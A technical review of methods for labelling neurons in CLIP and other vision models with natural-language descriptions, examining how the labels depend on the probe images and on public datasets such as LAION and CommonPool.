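MILAN, introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2022), generates a phrase to describe a neuron instead of choosing one from a list. It represents the neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, each masked to show where the neuron fired. The probe images need no labels, but the method needs a model that can describe these sets of masked images. To train one, the researchers collected descriptions of about 20,000 neurons from seven vision models, with three people describing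 each neuron.

A description can be true of the images and still too general to be useful. MILAN therefore rewards descriptions d that are likely for this set of images E, and subtracts something for those that are common overall:

> score(d) = log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

With λ = 1, this is the pointwise mutual information that OpenAI used to choose two-word search phrases for WIT. But λ = 1 also discourages ordinary words like "the" and produces clumsy phrases, so Hernandez and colleagues set λ to 0.2.

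Setting λ to 0.2 favours general labels. Suppose the model gives "text" a probability of 0.3 for a neuron's images and 0.05 overall, while "sale signs" gets 0.02 for those images and 0.0001 overall. "Sale signs" scores higher with λ = 1 (5.3 against 1.8), but "text" scores higher with λ = 0.2 (−0.6 against −2.1).

MILAN matched human descriptions better than Network Dissection did on four networks held out of MILAN's training. It had more trouble with unfamiliar subjects, describing a neuron for brass instruments as "noodle dishes" and one for sea life as "similar color patterns". *CoSy* (2024), a paper on evaluating neuron descriptions, notes that MILAN's need for a purpose-built dataset limits its use on other tasks.

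FALCON, described in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations* (Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2023), takes the words for its labels from existing captions. It crops each strongly activating image to the region that matters most to the neuron, then uses CLIP to find the five closest captions for each crop in LAION-400M. It scores each word by its best similarity to each crop, averaged over the crops.

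FALCON also looks for images that activate the network's other neurons much as the top images do, but do not strongly activate this one. It discards any word that also describes these images. For one neuron, the highest-scoring words were "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". White dogs of other breeds did not activate the neuron strongly, so FALCON dropped "white" and "dog". The remaining words fit the komondor, a breed with a long corded coat.

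The probe set must therefore contain near misses as well as strong examples. FALCON also requires more than ten images above a high activation threshold, and only about 20 per cent of the neurons that Kalibhat and colleagues examined had that many. Some of these neurons still had top images with no apparent common theme.

*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* uses GPT-4V, a general-purpose model that accepts images and text, to label neurons. The method arranges a neuron's top images in a grid and asks GPT-4V what they have in common. The probe set needs no captions, outlines or descriptions of neurons.

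Before asking, it removes images that don't fit with the rest. From the 50 top-activating images (100 in its test on CLIP), it keeps the set of 36 whose two most different images are as similar as possible in the output space of a CLIP encoder. This makes a clear answer more likely, but it can discard a whole facet. If a neuron's top 100 contained 60 varied pictures of Spider-Man and 40 nearly identical spider webs, the filter could keep only webs.

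This method produced usable labels for 99 of the first 100 neurons in the last layer of an ImageNet classifier, while FALCON did so for 11. Some of the 99 labels fit the photographs better than they fit the category. The neuron for tench, a fish, was labeled "people holding fish", presumably because anglers like to pose with their catch. From those photographs alone, neither GPT-4V nor a person could tell whether the neuron would respond to the fish without a person in the picture.

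### Two labellers on the same CLIP neurons

*LLM-assisted Concept Discovery* compared GPT-4V's labels with MILAN's for 512 CLIP neurons, using LAION-400M images as the probe set. MILAN labelled 168 of the neurons "text". For many of these, GPT-4V named the particular word or the subject of the text, such as video games. It labelled another neuron in the layer "nfl team merchandise". Across all 512 neurons, GPT-4V's labels used a wider vocabulary and contained the word "text" about 50 times, compared with more than 175 for MILAN.

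These counts measure how varied the labels are, and a specific label can still be wrong. But 168 neurons with visibly different top images received the same label, which suggests a limit of the labeller. MILAN was trained on neurons from networks that had learned from ImageNet or from Places365, a collection of scenes. Those networks had little need for separate neurons for different words, so MILAN's training data probably included few descriptions that distinguished one word from another. Its tendency to produce common phrases would make the problem worse.

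How much detail a label needs depends on its use. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on pictures that often had the category name written in a corner, then tested it on pictures with random category names. They used MILAN's labels to find 300 text-related neurons, and deleting 13 of these raised accuracy from 58.8 to 63.7 per cent. The label "text" was specific enough for that purpose, but it would be almost useless to someone who wants to know which brands or politicians CLIP recognises.

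### Which images to show

Even with the same probe set and the same ranking, the methods base their labels on different evidence.

| Method | Images behind the label | Part of each image used |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | All, but only the top 0.5 per cent of positions | Active positions |
| CLIP-Dissect | Top 100, weighted by rank | Whole image |
| MILAN | Top 15 | Active regions |
| FALCON | All above a threshold, at least 11 | Crop of the active region |
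| LLM-assisted concept discovery | 36 of the top 50 or 100 | Whole image |

All five methods concentrate on strong activations. Oikarinen and Weng sampled images from further down the activation ranking and found that their labels matched the top 0.1 per cent well but were only loosely related to most images from the top 1 and 5 per cent. Labels for colours matched these lower-ranked images better than other labels did.

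Part of this decline is arithmetic. ImageNet's validation set has 50 pictures of each category among its 50,000, or 0.1 per cent, so even a neuron that detected one category perfectly would have pictures of other things below its top 0.1 per cent. A mismatch at the top 1 per cent therefore doesn't prove that the label is bad. Judging the label requires knowing how strongly those lower-ranked images activate the neuron, which a ranking alone doesn't show.

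In *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023) group a neuron's non-zero activations into clusters from low to high, so that weaker activations get their own labels. They use the IoU formula to find the best description for each cluster, which can combine concepts with "and", "or" and "and not". This approach suits neurons like CLIP's Africa neuron, which responds mostly to people at medium levels and to national symbols at high ones. It still needs a probe set with outlines, and longer descriptions can raise the IoU without being more informative. La Rosa and colleagues therefore report several other measures, including the share of activations in each cluster that the description covers.

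In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) tested how much top images help. They had GPT-4o explain neurons from five examples, drawn either from the top 20 or at random from 23,000 image-text pairs. Another model used each explanation to predict where the neuron would respond in other images. They then measured how well these predictions correlated with the real activations.

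For neurons that respond mainly to images, the average correlation in InternVL 2.5 was 0.148 when explanations were based on top images and 0.132 when they were based on random ones. In LLaVA 1.5, the main model in the study, the averages were 0.160 and 0.140 respectively. The advantage of top images is small, even though scoring every explanation on pictures from the top 20 favoured them. All four correlations are very low, partly because the predictions could only mark a region as active or inactive.

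These results provide little direct evidence about CLIP because the neurons were in the parts of InternVL and LLaVA that generate text about images, not in a contrastively trained image encoder.

The study also suggests that isolating the part of an image that activates a neuron can produce a more specific label. GPT-4o labeled one neuron "indoor settings or rooms" from five ordinary photographs, but "lamps" after Xu and colleagues dimmed the parts that did not activate it. Cropping to the patch with the strongest response may still remove some of what caused that response, because a token deep in a vision transformer can carry information from the whole picture.

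Cropping also can't separate things that overlap. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (Bouanani, Berend and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a neuron that detects cartons but gets the label "cat" because its top images show cats sitting in cartons. Like FALCON, the paper's method looks for similar images that activate the neuron weakly. It pairs each top image with the most similar probe image that has below-average activation, then subtracts what the two have in common.

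The subtraction works on the lists of numbers that a CLIP-like encoder produces. Write a for the top image and b for its partner, each scaled to length 1:

> v = a − γ (a · b) b

Suppose image a scores 0.6 for "carton" and 0.8 for "cat", and image b, which shows a cat alone, scores 0 and 1. Before the subtraction, "cat" has the higher score. With γ = 1, v scores 0.6 for "carton" and 0 for "cat". Smaller values of γ remove less of the shared content, which is safer when the true concept and its companion are hard to tell apart. Bouanani and colleagues report that such pairs improve both the candidate labels and the final choice among them. But the probe set must contain cats without cartons, and adding more images wouldn't help if every cat in them sits in a carton.

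### When CLIP labels CLIP

CLIP-Dissect and FALCON use CLIP to connect images with words, and LLM-assisted concept discovery uses it to filter images. When the neuron also belongs to CLIP, the labeller and the network under study may have learned from the same undisclosed pictures. The labeller can then recognise many of the celebrities, brands and characters that CLIP's neurons respond to, which Broden's labels don't cover, but it can also share the network's mistakes.

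Goh and colleagues showed that CLIP can classify an apple as an iPod if someone attaches a note with the word "iPod" to it. If CLIP-Dissect's probe set included such pictures and a neuron responded to the written word, CLIP would rate the pictures as good matches for "iPod" and the neuron would activate strongly on them, so the label "iPod" would score well. A person would notice that the pictures show apples and that the neuron might be responding to the text.

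A simple model shows how shared errors inflate a score. Let c be the true presence of a concept in a picture. Suppose that the neuron's activation is c + e₁ and that CLIP's estimate of the concept is c + e₂. If c and the two errors vary equally, and neither error is related to c, then

> correlation between neuron and estimate = (1 + r) / 2

where r is the correlation between the errors. With independent errors, the result is 0.5. If r is 0.8, it rises to 0.9, although neither the neuron nor the estimate has become any more accurate.

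Web captions rarely mention a white background or a watermark, so CLIP's text encoder may have no good match for them, even if a neuron in its image encoder detects them. CLIP-Dissect missed the white-background neuron in an ImageNet classifier, so this weakness can also affect labels for other networks' neurons. It may matter more for CLIP if its training data included many product photos.

Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that their method works well only for images and concepts that CLIP handles well, which probably excludes astronomical images. They measured their 95 per cent accuracy on an ImageNet classifier, which was trained differently from CLIP. That figure may not hold for CLIP's own neurons, which have no category names to check the labels against.

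Using a labeller with different training data should reduce the overlap. Bouanani and colleagues label sparse autoencoder features from CLIP models with an encoder trained on DataComp-XL, another web collection, and use Google's SigLIP for one of their evaluation scores. But all of these encoders learned from captioned web images, so they may still share associations that are common online. A direct test would label the same CLIP neurons with OpenAI's encoder and with one trained on other data, then ask people to judge the results on pictures where the writing and the object conflict. The judges would also need to check cases where the two encoders agree, since both could be making the same mistake.

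## How much does the label change when the probe images change?

Several experiments on image classifiers have measured how much a neuron's label changes when the probe images change. In the most direct one, about half of the neurons got a very different label from a second probe set.

### One classifier, two probe sets

Ramaswamy and colleagues took a ResNet-18 trained to sort pictures into the 365 scene categories of Places365 and labelled its neurons twice with Network Dissection, once using ADE20k (19,733 pictures) as the probe set and once using Pascal (10,103 pictures). Both collections are part of Broden. In the second-to-last layer, 123 neurons passed the method's cutoff of 0.04 with both probe sets. The researchers report in the main text that 60 of these (49 per cent) got very different labels, but they give the number as 69 (56 per cent) in the appendix and don't explain the difference.

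| Neuron | Label from ADE20k (IoU) | Label from Pascal (IoU) |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | plant (0.08) | potted plant (0.19) |
| 435 | runway (0.07) | airplane (0.19) |
| 239 | pool table (0.07) | horse (0.17) |
| 257 | tent (0.04) | bus (0.28) |
| 446 | pool table (0.19) | TV (0.09) |

The paper treats the first two pairs as similar and the other three as very different. The 123 neurons exclude those that passed the cutoff with only one collection, although the labels of those excluded neurons also depend on the probe set.

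One likely cause is that the same things appear at very different rates in the two collections. Dogs appear in 12.0 per cent of Pascal's pictures and 0.5 per cent of ADE20k's. Suppose a neuron fires for 90 per cent of pictures with a dog and 1 per cent of pictures without one. Its IoU with "dog", counted in whole pictures, is 0.108 / 0.129 = 0.84 at Pascal's rate and 0.0045 / 0.015 = 0.30 at ADE20k's, even though the neuron responds to dogs in the same way in both cases.

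The images also differ in ways these rates don't capture. Pascal's bedroom images tend to show a person or an animal asleep on a bed, with little of the room in view, while ADE20k's show the whole room.

Polysemanticity could also explain the result, since a neuron that responds to several concepts might be labeled with a different one in each collection. Ramaswamy and colleagues checked this by scoring both of a neuron's labels on both collections. Only 7 of the 69 neurons had both labels score above 0.04 on the same collection, so the team rejected polysemanticity as the main cause.

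The true number may be higher than 7, because Network Dissection uses only the top 0.5 per cent of activations in each collection. Suppose a neuron responds strongly to pool tables and slightly less strongly to horses. If pool tables are common in a collection, they can fill the top 0.5 per cent, and "horse" scores close to zero. If they are rare, horses fill it instead, and "pool table" scores close to zero. The check would miss this neuron even though it responds to both.

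The two collections also use different names for some things, such as "autobus", "plane" and "railroad train" in ADE20k for Pascal's "bus", "airplane" and "train". For 18 of the 69 neurons, the Pascal label is one of these three, and the paper gives its score on ADE20k as zero, perhaps only because ADE20k has no label with that name. But naming can't explain every change. Neuron 257 scored 0.28 for "bus" on Pascal, while its top label on ADE20k was "tent" at 0.04, so "autobus" can't have scored higher than that.

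Some neurons may respond to something that neither probe set has a label for. Neuron 446, for example, might detect framed rectangles, which would fit both pool tables and televisions. Network Dissection takes its candidate labels from the probe set, so the experiment changed the images and the candidate labels together and can't fully separate their effects.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also tried TCAV, which looks for a direction in a layer's activations that corresponds to a concept. They learned directions for 32 concepts from each collection. The two directions for each concept both recognised it well, but their average cosine similarity was below 0.1, so they were almost unrelated. The vocabulary can't explain this difference, because the directions in each pair had the same name.

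The researchers advise choosing a probe set that matches the training distribution, and they suggest a rough test of how well it does. The test replaces the classifier's last layer with a new one trained on the probe set to reproduce the original predictions. The new layer reproduced 75.7 per cent of them with ADE20k and 63.7 per cent with Pascal. It reproduced 89.3 per cent for a bird classifier with a probe set similar to its training data.

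This test does not require the original model's training images, so outsiders could adapt it to CLIP by training the new layer to reproduce CLIP's choices from a list of captions. The results are hard to interpret, though, because ADE20k has almost twice as many pictures as Pascal, which would help the new layer whatever the pictures showed.

### Naming dogs without pictures of dogs

Oikarinen and Weng got a more encouraging result with CLIP-Dissect. They labelled the last layer of an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 using the training images of CIFAR-100, whose tiny photographs include no dogs or birds. CLIP-Dissect still gave the right breed for 46 of 118 dog-breed neurons (39 per cent) and the right species for 22 of 59 bird neurons (37 per cent). For example, it identified the neurons for the little blue heron and the great white heron from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs.

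CLIP-Dissect can find a label for a concept that no probe image shows, because it only needs the neuron's activations to follow a similar pattern across the images to CLIP's similarity scores for that label. For example, a heron neuron may respond slightly more to a grey-blue animal in water than to a bus, and CLIP may also rate that animal a slightly better match for "little blue heron". Network Dissection can't find such a label, because a concept that appears in no probe image always has an IoU of zero.

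Oikarinen and Weng also measured how much accuracy drops with the wrong probe images. They changed only the probe set, keeping the same network and 1,000 candidate names. The table shows the share of neurons named correctly by SoftWPMI, their preferred score, and by WPMI, a simpler version that weights the top 28 images equally.

| Probe set | Pictures | SoftWPMI | WPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 training set | 50,000 | 46.2% | 23.8% |
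| Broden | about 63,000 | 70.5% | 47.1% |
| ImageNet validation set | 50,000 | 95.0% | 87.0% |
| ImageNet validation set and Broden | about 113,000 | 95.4% | 86.9% |

CIFAR-100 and ImageNet supplied the same number of pictures, so the fall from 95.0 to 46.2 per cent must come from differences in the pictures themselves, including their size (CIFAR-100's are only 32 pixels wide).

Broden on its own gave worse results than ImageNet, but adding it to ImageNet did almost no harm, presumably because few of its pictures displaced ImageNet's from the top 100. For a method that relies on strong activations, leaving out suitable pictures seems riskier than including unsuitable ones, at least when each neuron has one clear concept.

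The scoring rule also affects how much a label depends on the probe set. WPMI was 8 points less accurate than SoftWPMI with ImageNet as the probe set, but only about half as accurate with CIFAR-100.

The dog and bird neurons show that a method can sometimes infer a concept from pictures that don't contain it. But these neurons are unusually easy cases, because training tied each one to a single named category. Many of CLIP's neurons have several facets and no agreed name. Even for the dog neurons, the method failed to name the right breed 61 per cent of the time, and someone with only CIFAR-100 pictures could not tell which labels to trust.

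### How much a larger sample helps

Yan and colleagues used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in a ResNet-50, with probe sets of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 50,000 ImageNet pictures. Across the four sizes, one neuron got the labels "merchandising", "slogan" and "signage", and another got "python", "sculpture" and "reptiles". They concluded that labels became more accurate with more pictures, but they based this on examples and did not count how often labels improved.

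Part of the change arises because CLIP-Dissect uses only the 100 pictures with the highest activation. These are the top 0.2 per cent of a 50,000-picture set, but they are all of a 100-picture set, including pictures the neuron barely responds to. A larger set therefore also shifts the label towards what activates the neuron most strongly.

Yan and colleagues' bound on scores also limits how far the chosen label can fall short of the best one. If every candidate's score is within r of its true value, the chosen label's true score is at most 2r below the best candidate's. The factor is 2 because the chosen label's score may be r too high and the best label's r too low.

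The size of r depends on how one measures agreement between a neuron and a concept. One common measure, AUROC, is the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the neuron more than a random picture without it. A useless label scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. For AUROC,

> r = √[ ln(2|C| / δ) / (2ρ(1 − ρ)n) ]

where |C| is the number of candidate labels, n is the number of pictures, ρ is the share of pictures that show the concept, and δ is the accepted chance of error. With 1,000 labels, 50,000 pictures and δ = 0.05, the numerator is ln 40,000, or about 10.6.

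| Share of pictures with the concept (ρ) | Number of such pictures | r | 2r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5,000 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| 0.001 | 50 | 0.33 | 0.65 |

The guarantee in the second row is useless because 2r exceeds the whole gap between a useless label and a perfect one. Making r as small as in the first row would take about 4.5 million pictures. The second row is a realistic case, since it matches a category in ImageNet's validation set. The number of candidate labels matters far less, since raising it from 1,000 to 20,000 would increase r by only 13 per cent.

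The bound covers the worst case, and real errors can be much smaller. CLIP-Dissect named 95 per cent of the ImageNet neurons correctly with 50 pictures per category, although it uses a different measure. In a test on similar neurons, Yan and colleagues found that AUROC became accurate unusually quickly as they added pictures. They suggest this is because such neurons separate their own category from the others well.

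Other measures use only some of the pictures. Precision uses those where the neuron fires, recall uses those that show the concept, and IoU uses those that meet either condition. If a neuron fires for 5 per cent of 50,000 pictures and the concept appears in 0.1 per cent, r is about 0.05 for precision and IoU but 0.33 for recall.

This does not necessarily favour IoU for rare concepts, because the true IoU was only about 0.02 in the earlier simulation of a concept this rare, and an error of 0.05 could easily hide it. For all of these measures, halving r takes four times as many pictures.

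A very rare concept may not appear in the probe set. If one picture in a million shows it, the chance that n random pictures all miss it is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ. That is about 95 per cent for 50,000 pictures and 28 per cent for 1.28 million, roughly the size of ImageNet's training set. A probe set needs about 3 million pictures for a 95 per cent chance of including at least one example. At that rate, WIT's 400 million pairs would contain about 400 examples.

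### Relabelling neurons with resampled pictures

Someone with only one probe set can still estimate how much a label depends on which images the set happens to contain. Yan and colleagues do this with the bootstrap, a standard statistical technique.

1. Draw a picture at random from the probe set, put it back and draw again, until the new set is as large as the original. It will contain about 63 per cent of the original pictures, some of them more than once.
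2. Label the neuron with this new set.
3. Repeat both steps 100 times and count how often each label wins.
4. Starting with the most frequent label, collect labels until they account for at least 95 of the 100 runs. These are the plausible labels for the neuron.

The procedure adds little computing time because the network processes each picture only once. In one test, 100 runs added about 30 per cent to CLIP-Dissect's computing time. The researchers compared three networks by how often, on average, a neuron received its most frequent label.

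| Network | CLIP-Dissect | Network Dissection |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 66.9% | 79.2% |
| ViT-B/16, a vision transformer | 51.2% | 91.3% |
| ConvNeXt-Base, a newer convolutional network | 53.7% | 27.8% |

Labels can therefore change often even when all the pictures come from the same collection. Network Dissection was more stable than CLIP-Dissect on two of the networks and much less stable on the third, so a method's stability on one network is weak evidence of its stability on another.

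Some of the changes between ADE20k and Pascal may also have been due to chance. If a neuron gets its most frequent label in 79 per cent of runs, two runs could give it different labels up to 37 per cent of the time. This comparison is rough, because Ramaswamy and colleagues studied a different network and counted only changes to very different labels. They did not report how often labels changed between two random samples of the same collection, which would have shown how much of the effect was due to chance.

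Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the plausible labels include the right one. They assume that the right label is on the candidate list and that its true score beats every other label's by a fixed margin. The lower limit rises with more probe images or a wider margin and falls with more candidates. The formulas in the main text and the appendix differ, so relying on an exact percentage would be unwise.

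The proof also treats the 100 runs as independent trials, although they all reuse the same original pictures. If that sample is unrepresentative, all 100 runs will be affected.

Deliberate changes to the probe images can also alter a label. *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features* (2023) describes an attack on 2,532 of Broden's 63,296 pictures, or 4 per cent. Changing their pixel values by at most 3 steps out of 255 changed a neuron's Network Dissection label from "bus" to "bed". This is a worst case, because ordinary pictures don't contain changes designed to alter a label, but it does mean that a small part of a probe set can determine the label.

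### Sampling error and distribution mismatch

Resampling a collection can't show what another collection would have revealed. Suppose the pictures come from distribution Q, but the researcher wants to know about distribution P. For CLIP, Q might be ImageNet and P might be WIT. The total error has two parts:

> score on the sample − true score under P = (score on the sample − true score under Q) + (true score under Q − true score under P)

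The first part of the error is sampling error, which shrinks with more pictures. Yan and colleagues' bounds and bootstrap both address it, but neither measures the second part, distribution mismatch. For the hypothetical dog neuron, estimating its IoU on Pascal from ADE20k would give an error of 0.30 − 0.84 = −0.54, however many pictures ADE20k had.

A stable label can therefore be misleading. With 50,000 wildlife photographs, "spider" might win all 100 bootstrap runs for the Spider-Man neuron.

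AUROC compares a neuron's activations on pictures that show a concept with its activations on pictures that don't, so it stays the same if the concept only becomes more or less common. It would still change if the dogs in one collection looked different from the dogs in the other, and it needs a very large sample when the concept is rare.

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied BERT using four text collections and found that a simple classifier could tell with high accuracy which collection a sentence came from, using only BERT's representation of it. Each collection therefore covers its own region of what BERT can represent, and its top-activating sentences are only the most extreme ones in that region.

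When the researchers compared a neuron's ten strongest activations from each of two collections of sentences, the ranges overlapped in only 38 per cent of cases. In the others, all ten sentences from one collection activated the neuron more than any sentence from the other. Someone with two probe sets should therefore compare the activations as well as the labels. If the top images in one set activate a CLIP neuron much less than those in the other, a label based only on the set with weaker activations describes only the neuron's weaker responses.

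Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. This was true of 23 to 30 per cent of the word-neuron pairs within a single collection, but only 1.9 per cent in all four. The researchers suggested looking for similar effects in images.

### Recent work on CLIP and similar models

Several recent papers acknowledge that labels depend on the probe set. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, for example, warns that a set with limited coverage can bias the label, though it does not test CLIP's own neurons.

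In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in all 12 blocks of a CLIP vision transformer, with ImageNet's validation images and Broden as the combined probe set. Because scores vary with the probe set, they kept the labels that scored above their layer's average instead of applying a fixed cutoff. This makes models easier to compare, but it doesn't show whether different images would have changed the labels.

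In CLIP's later layers, about a quarter of the labelled neurons got a label for an activity, such as golf or cooking. Names, such as "fujifilm", accounted for less than 5 per cent in every layer. These layers may contain few neurons for names, but the probe images could also explain the low figure, because ImageNet and Broden were not designed to cover celebrities or brands.

*Sparse CLIP* (2026) studies a CLIP-like model trained to have few features active at once. It names each feature after the words that activate it most from a list of 98,619, and compares these words with the feature's top images among 80,000 random pictures from MetaCLIP, a web collection. The words and images matched for most features, including one that responded exclusively to David Beckham. A match is stronger evidence than either words or images alone, because they are such different inputs. But the image sample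 is small for rare subjects. If something appears in one picture in 100,000, there is a 45 per cent chance that none of the 80,000 shows it.

Sparse autoencoder features from image encoders such as CLIP can remain useful when the images change. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025) trained classifiers on such features using ImageNet photographs, and the features generalised to other images of the same categories, including pencil sketches and artistic renditions. This doesn't show that the features' labels generalise too, because a classifier can use a feature successfully even if the feature is mislabelled.

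Choosing more suitable probe images doesn't guarantee good labels. *Discovering Hidden Visual Concepts Beyond Linguistic Input in Infant Learning* (2025) examines a model trained on what a young child saw and heard. It uses photographs of objects as probe images because they are closer than ImageNet to what infants recognise, but CLIP-Dissect still gave some neurons labels that didn't fit the images that activated them most.

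None of these papers reports labelling the same CLIP neurons with two different probe sets. A fairly simple, direct test would be to draw two random samples of 50,000 pictures from ImageNet and two from a web collection, then label the same neurons with each sample, using the same method and candidate words. Disagreement between samples from the same collection would measure the effect of chance, and any additional disagreement between the collections would measure the effect of mismatch.

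Suppose the labels agreed for 70 per cent of neurons within each collection but for only 40 per cent between them. Chance would account for 30 points of disagreement, and the choice of collection would add another 30. The comparison would not show which public collection gives labels closer to those WIT would give.

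## Which public images can stand in for an undisclosed training corpus?

A public collection that stands in for WIT should contain the kinds of image that activate CLIP's neurons, in roughly the proportions CLIP saw during training. Outsiders can look for those kinds of image in a collection, but they can't check whether the proportions match. Recording activations requires only images, but captions still matter because the makers of most large collections used them to decide which images to keep.

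### The main candidates

The largest collections come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages collected since 2008. The non-profit LAION used it to build LAION-400M and LAION-5B. CommonPool is the starting material for DataComp, a project that compares ways of selecting training data. With MetaCLIP, researchers at Meta and two universities tried to rebuild OpenAI's collection from its published outline.

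| Collection | Images | Source and selection | Availability | Likely gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1.3 million | Photographs in 1,000 categories | Public | Celebrities, logos, memes, written words as a subject |
| Broden | 63,296 | Older collections with labels, mostly outlines | Public | As for ImageNet |
| YFCC100M | 99 million | Flickr uploads | Public | Product shots, clean logos, memes |
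| OpenAI's YFCC subset | 15 million | Photos with an English title or description | Public photos | As for YFCC100M |
| Conceptual Captions | 3 or 12 million | Web images with cleaned captions | Public | Memes and other images with messy captions |
| LAION-400M, LAION-5B | 400 million, 5.85 billion | Common Crawl, filtered with CLIP | Links to a cleaned LAION-5B, on application | Images that CLIP matched poorly with their captions |
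| CommonPool | 12.8 billion | Common Crawl, no CLIP filter | Links | Sexual images, clear faces |
| MetaCLIP | 400 million to 2.5 billion | Common Crawl, OpenAI's recipe | Code and word counts | Sexual images, clear faces |

The likely gaps are mostly inferences from how the makers chose the images, not counts of what each collection contains.

YFCC100M is the only candidate OpenAI has named as a source of WIT, so CLIP probably trained on some of its photos. But Flickr photos may be only a small part of WIT, and they are mostly people's own pictures. For a brand neuron, the probe images would show the logo on shirts and shopfronts more often than as a clean graphic. Many photos also have uninformative titles, which makes particular subjects harder to find.

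CommonPool is much closer to the web as a whole. According to *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025), CommonPool's makers downloaded 16.8 billion images with their alt text, then removed those that automatic filters flagged as sexual or toxic and those that duplicated images in standard test sets. CommonPool should therefore overlap little with ImageNet's test images, so a probe set can include both.

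The standard download scripts for CommonPool also blur every face they detect, according to *DataComp* (2023). This makes neurons that respond to particular people much harder to explain. *DataComp* warns that distinctive clothing can still identify some celebrities and athletes. A neuron for a footballer might therefore respond to the player's shirt in the blurred pictures, and a researcher could mistake it for a neuron for the club.

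Filters for sexual content cause a similar problem. OpenAI's neuron 1543 responds to pornographic images, so its strongest activations in a filtered collection would come from milder pictures, and a researcher could give it a harmless label.

LAION's collections contain only links to images. On 19 December 2023, LAION withdrew LAION-5B after David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory identified 1,008 links to suspected child sexual abuse material. On 30 August 2024, LAION released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned dataset with 5.5 billion links (LAION, 2024). It comes in two versions, one of which also excludes most other sexual content. Researchers must give their affiliation to get access.

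Web pages also change, so two researchers who download the same list of links in different years may get different probe images. CommonPool's files include a hash of each image, a short code computed from its contents, which lets a researcher check whether the picture at a link has changed.

### CLIP helped choose LAION's images

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) started with about 50 billion image-caption pairs. It used CLIP, mostly OpenAI's ViT-B/32 model, to compute the cosine similarity between each image and its caption, and discarded pairs below a cutoff. This removed about 90 per cent of the pairs.

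The CLIP score cutoffs were 0.30 for LAION-400M, 0.28 for English captions in LAION-5B and 0.26 for its other captions, which a multilingual version of CLIP scored. *Who's in and who's out?* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) also gives the cutoffs for DataComp's filter, which keeps the best-scoring 30 per cent of CommonPool. Keeping that share requires a cutoff of 0.281 with ViT-B/32 but 0.243 with the larger ViT-L/14, so a cutoff is hard to interpret without knowing which model produced the scores.

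Using LAION to explain CLIP is partly circular, because LAION was filtered using CLIP's scores for how well each image matches its caption. Suppose a web page shows an apple with a note that reads "iPod" stuck to it, and the caption is "an apple on my desk". CLIP may mistake the apple for an iPod and score the pair too low to pass the filter. The pair would be more likely to pass if the caption mentioned an iPod. The filter therefore tends to remove pictures that CLIP misreads, which are some of the most useful for finding out whether a neuron responds to an object or to the writing on it.

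The filter can also change which facet of a neuron appears dominant. If facet k makes up a share aₖ of the pictures that activate the neuron, and the filter keeps a fraction pₖ of them, then

> share of facet k after filtering = aₖ pₖ / Σⱼ aⱼ pⱼ

Two equally common facets will no longer be equally common after filtering if CLIP matches one to its captions more reliably than the other.

The filter may also bring a web collection closer to WIT. It would do so if CLIP favours pairs like those it was trained on, which Hong and colleagues find plausible but can't confirm without WIT. *Demystifying CLIP Data* (Xu, Xie et al., 2023), which introduced MetaCLIP, describes the filter as a way of distilling information about WIT from the trained model.

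But a similarity score measures how well an image fits its caption, not how common such images were in WIT. A clear photo of a dog on a beach with an accurate caption would probably pass the filter whether WIT had a thousand such photos or a million. The filter may therefore favour the right kinds of image but keep them in the wrong proportions.

LAION also removed pairs with captions shorter than five characters. Xu and colleagues point out that this kind of rule discards useful captions such as "dog".

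### What a CLIP filter removes

To see what the filter changes, Hong and colleagues used it with ViT-L/14 to reduce 12.8 million CommonPool pairs to 3.84 million. They then compared how often it kept different kinds of pairs.

The filter kept pairs with English captions at more than twice the rate of other pairs. In a random sample of 100,000 pairs, 35.5 per cent had English captions, and the filter kept 48 per cent of these. Since it kept 30 per cent overall, it must have kept about 20 per cent of the rest. If half of the pictures that activate a neuron have English captions, a filter with these rates would raise that share to about 71 per cent. This may be an improvement for CLIP, because OpenAI also filtered WIT for English.

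Other changes are harder to defend. The filter removed captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" more often than captions with most other identity words. It also kept more images from Western websites than from non-Western ones, and this difference sometimes remained among English captions alone. Filtering would therefore make images from underrepresented regions even rarer, which could affect labels for CLIP's region neurons, including the Africa neuron.

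The researchers also ran Amazon's face-analysis software on 100,000 images and examined the roughly 11,000 in which it detected exactly one face. The software classified 42.1 per cent more faces as male than as female before filtering, and 63.9 per cent more after. The filter removed older women more often than older men, but boys more often than girls.

Hong and colleagues stress that software can misjudge gender and age, and that the words in a caption only roughly indicate who is in the picture. Their results also don't show that CLIP penalises a group as such, because some groups may appear more often on websites with poor captions. The cause matters less to someone building a probe set, since the images are missing either way.

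The filter kept images from stock photo sites at a rate 20 percentage points above that of the next category of website. It also kept a high share of images from online shops. Sites where people post their own content, such as Pinterest and WordPress, were common in the data but did not have especially high rates.

Many stock photos carry watermarks, so the filter may make watermarks more common and memes rarer, though the study did not count either. LAION-5B is unusually convenient for testing a suspected watermark neuron because it includes an automatic watermark score for each image. Researchers could compare the neuron's activations on high-scoring and low-scoring images from the same kinds of website.

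### Rebuilding OpenAI's recipe without CLIP

Xu and colleagues avoided using CLIP as a filter. They followed OpenAI's outline as closely as they could and filled in the missing details themselves.

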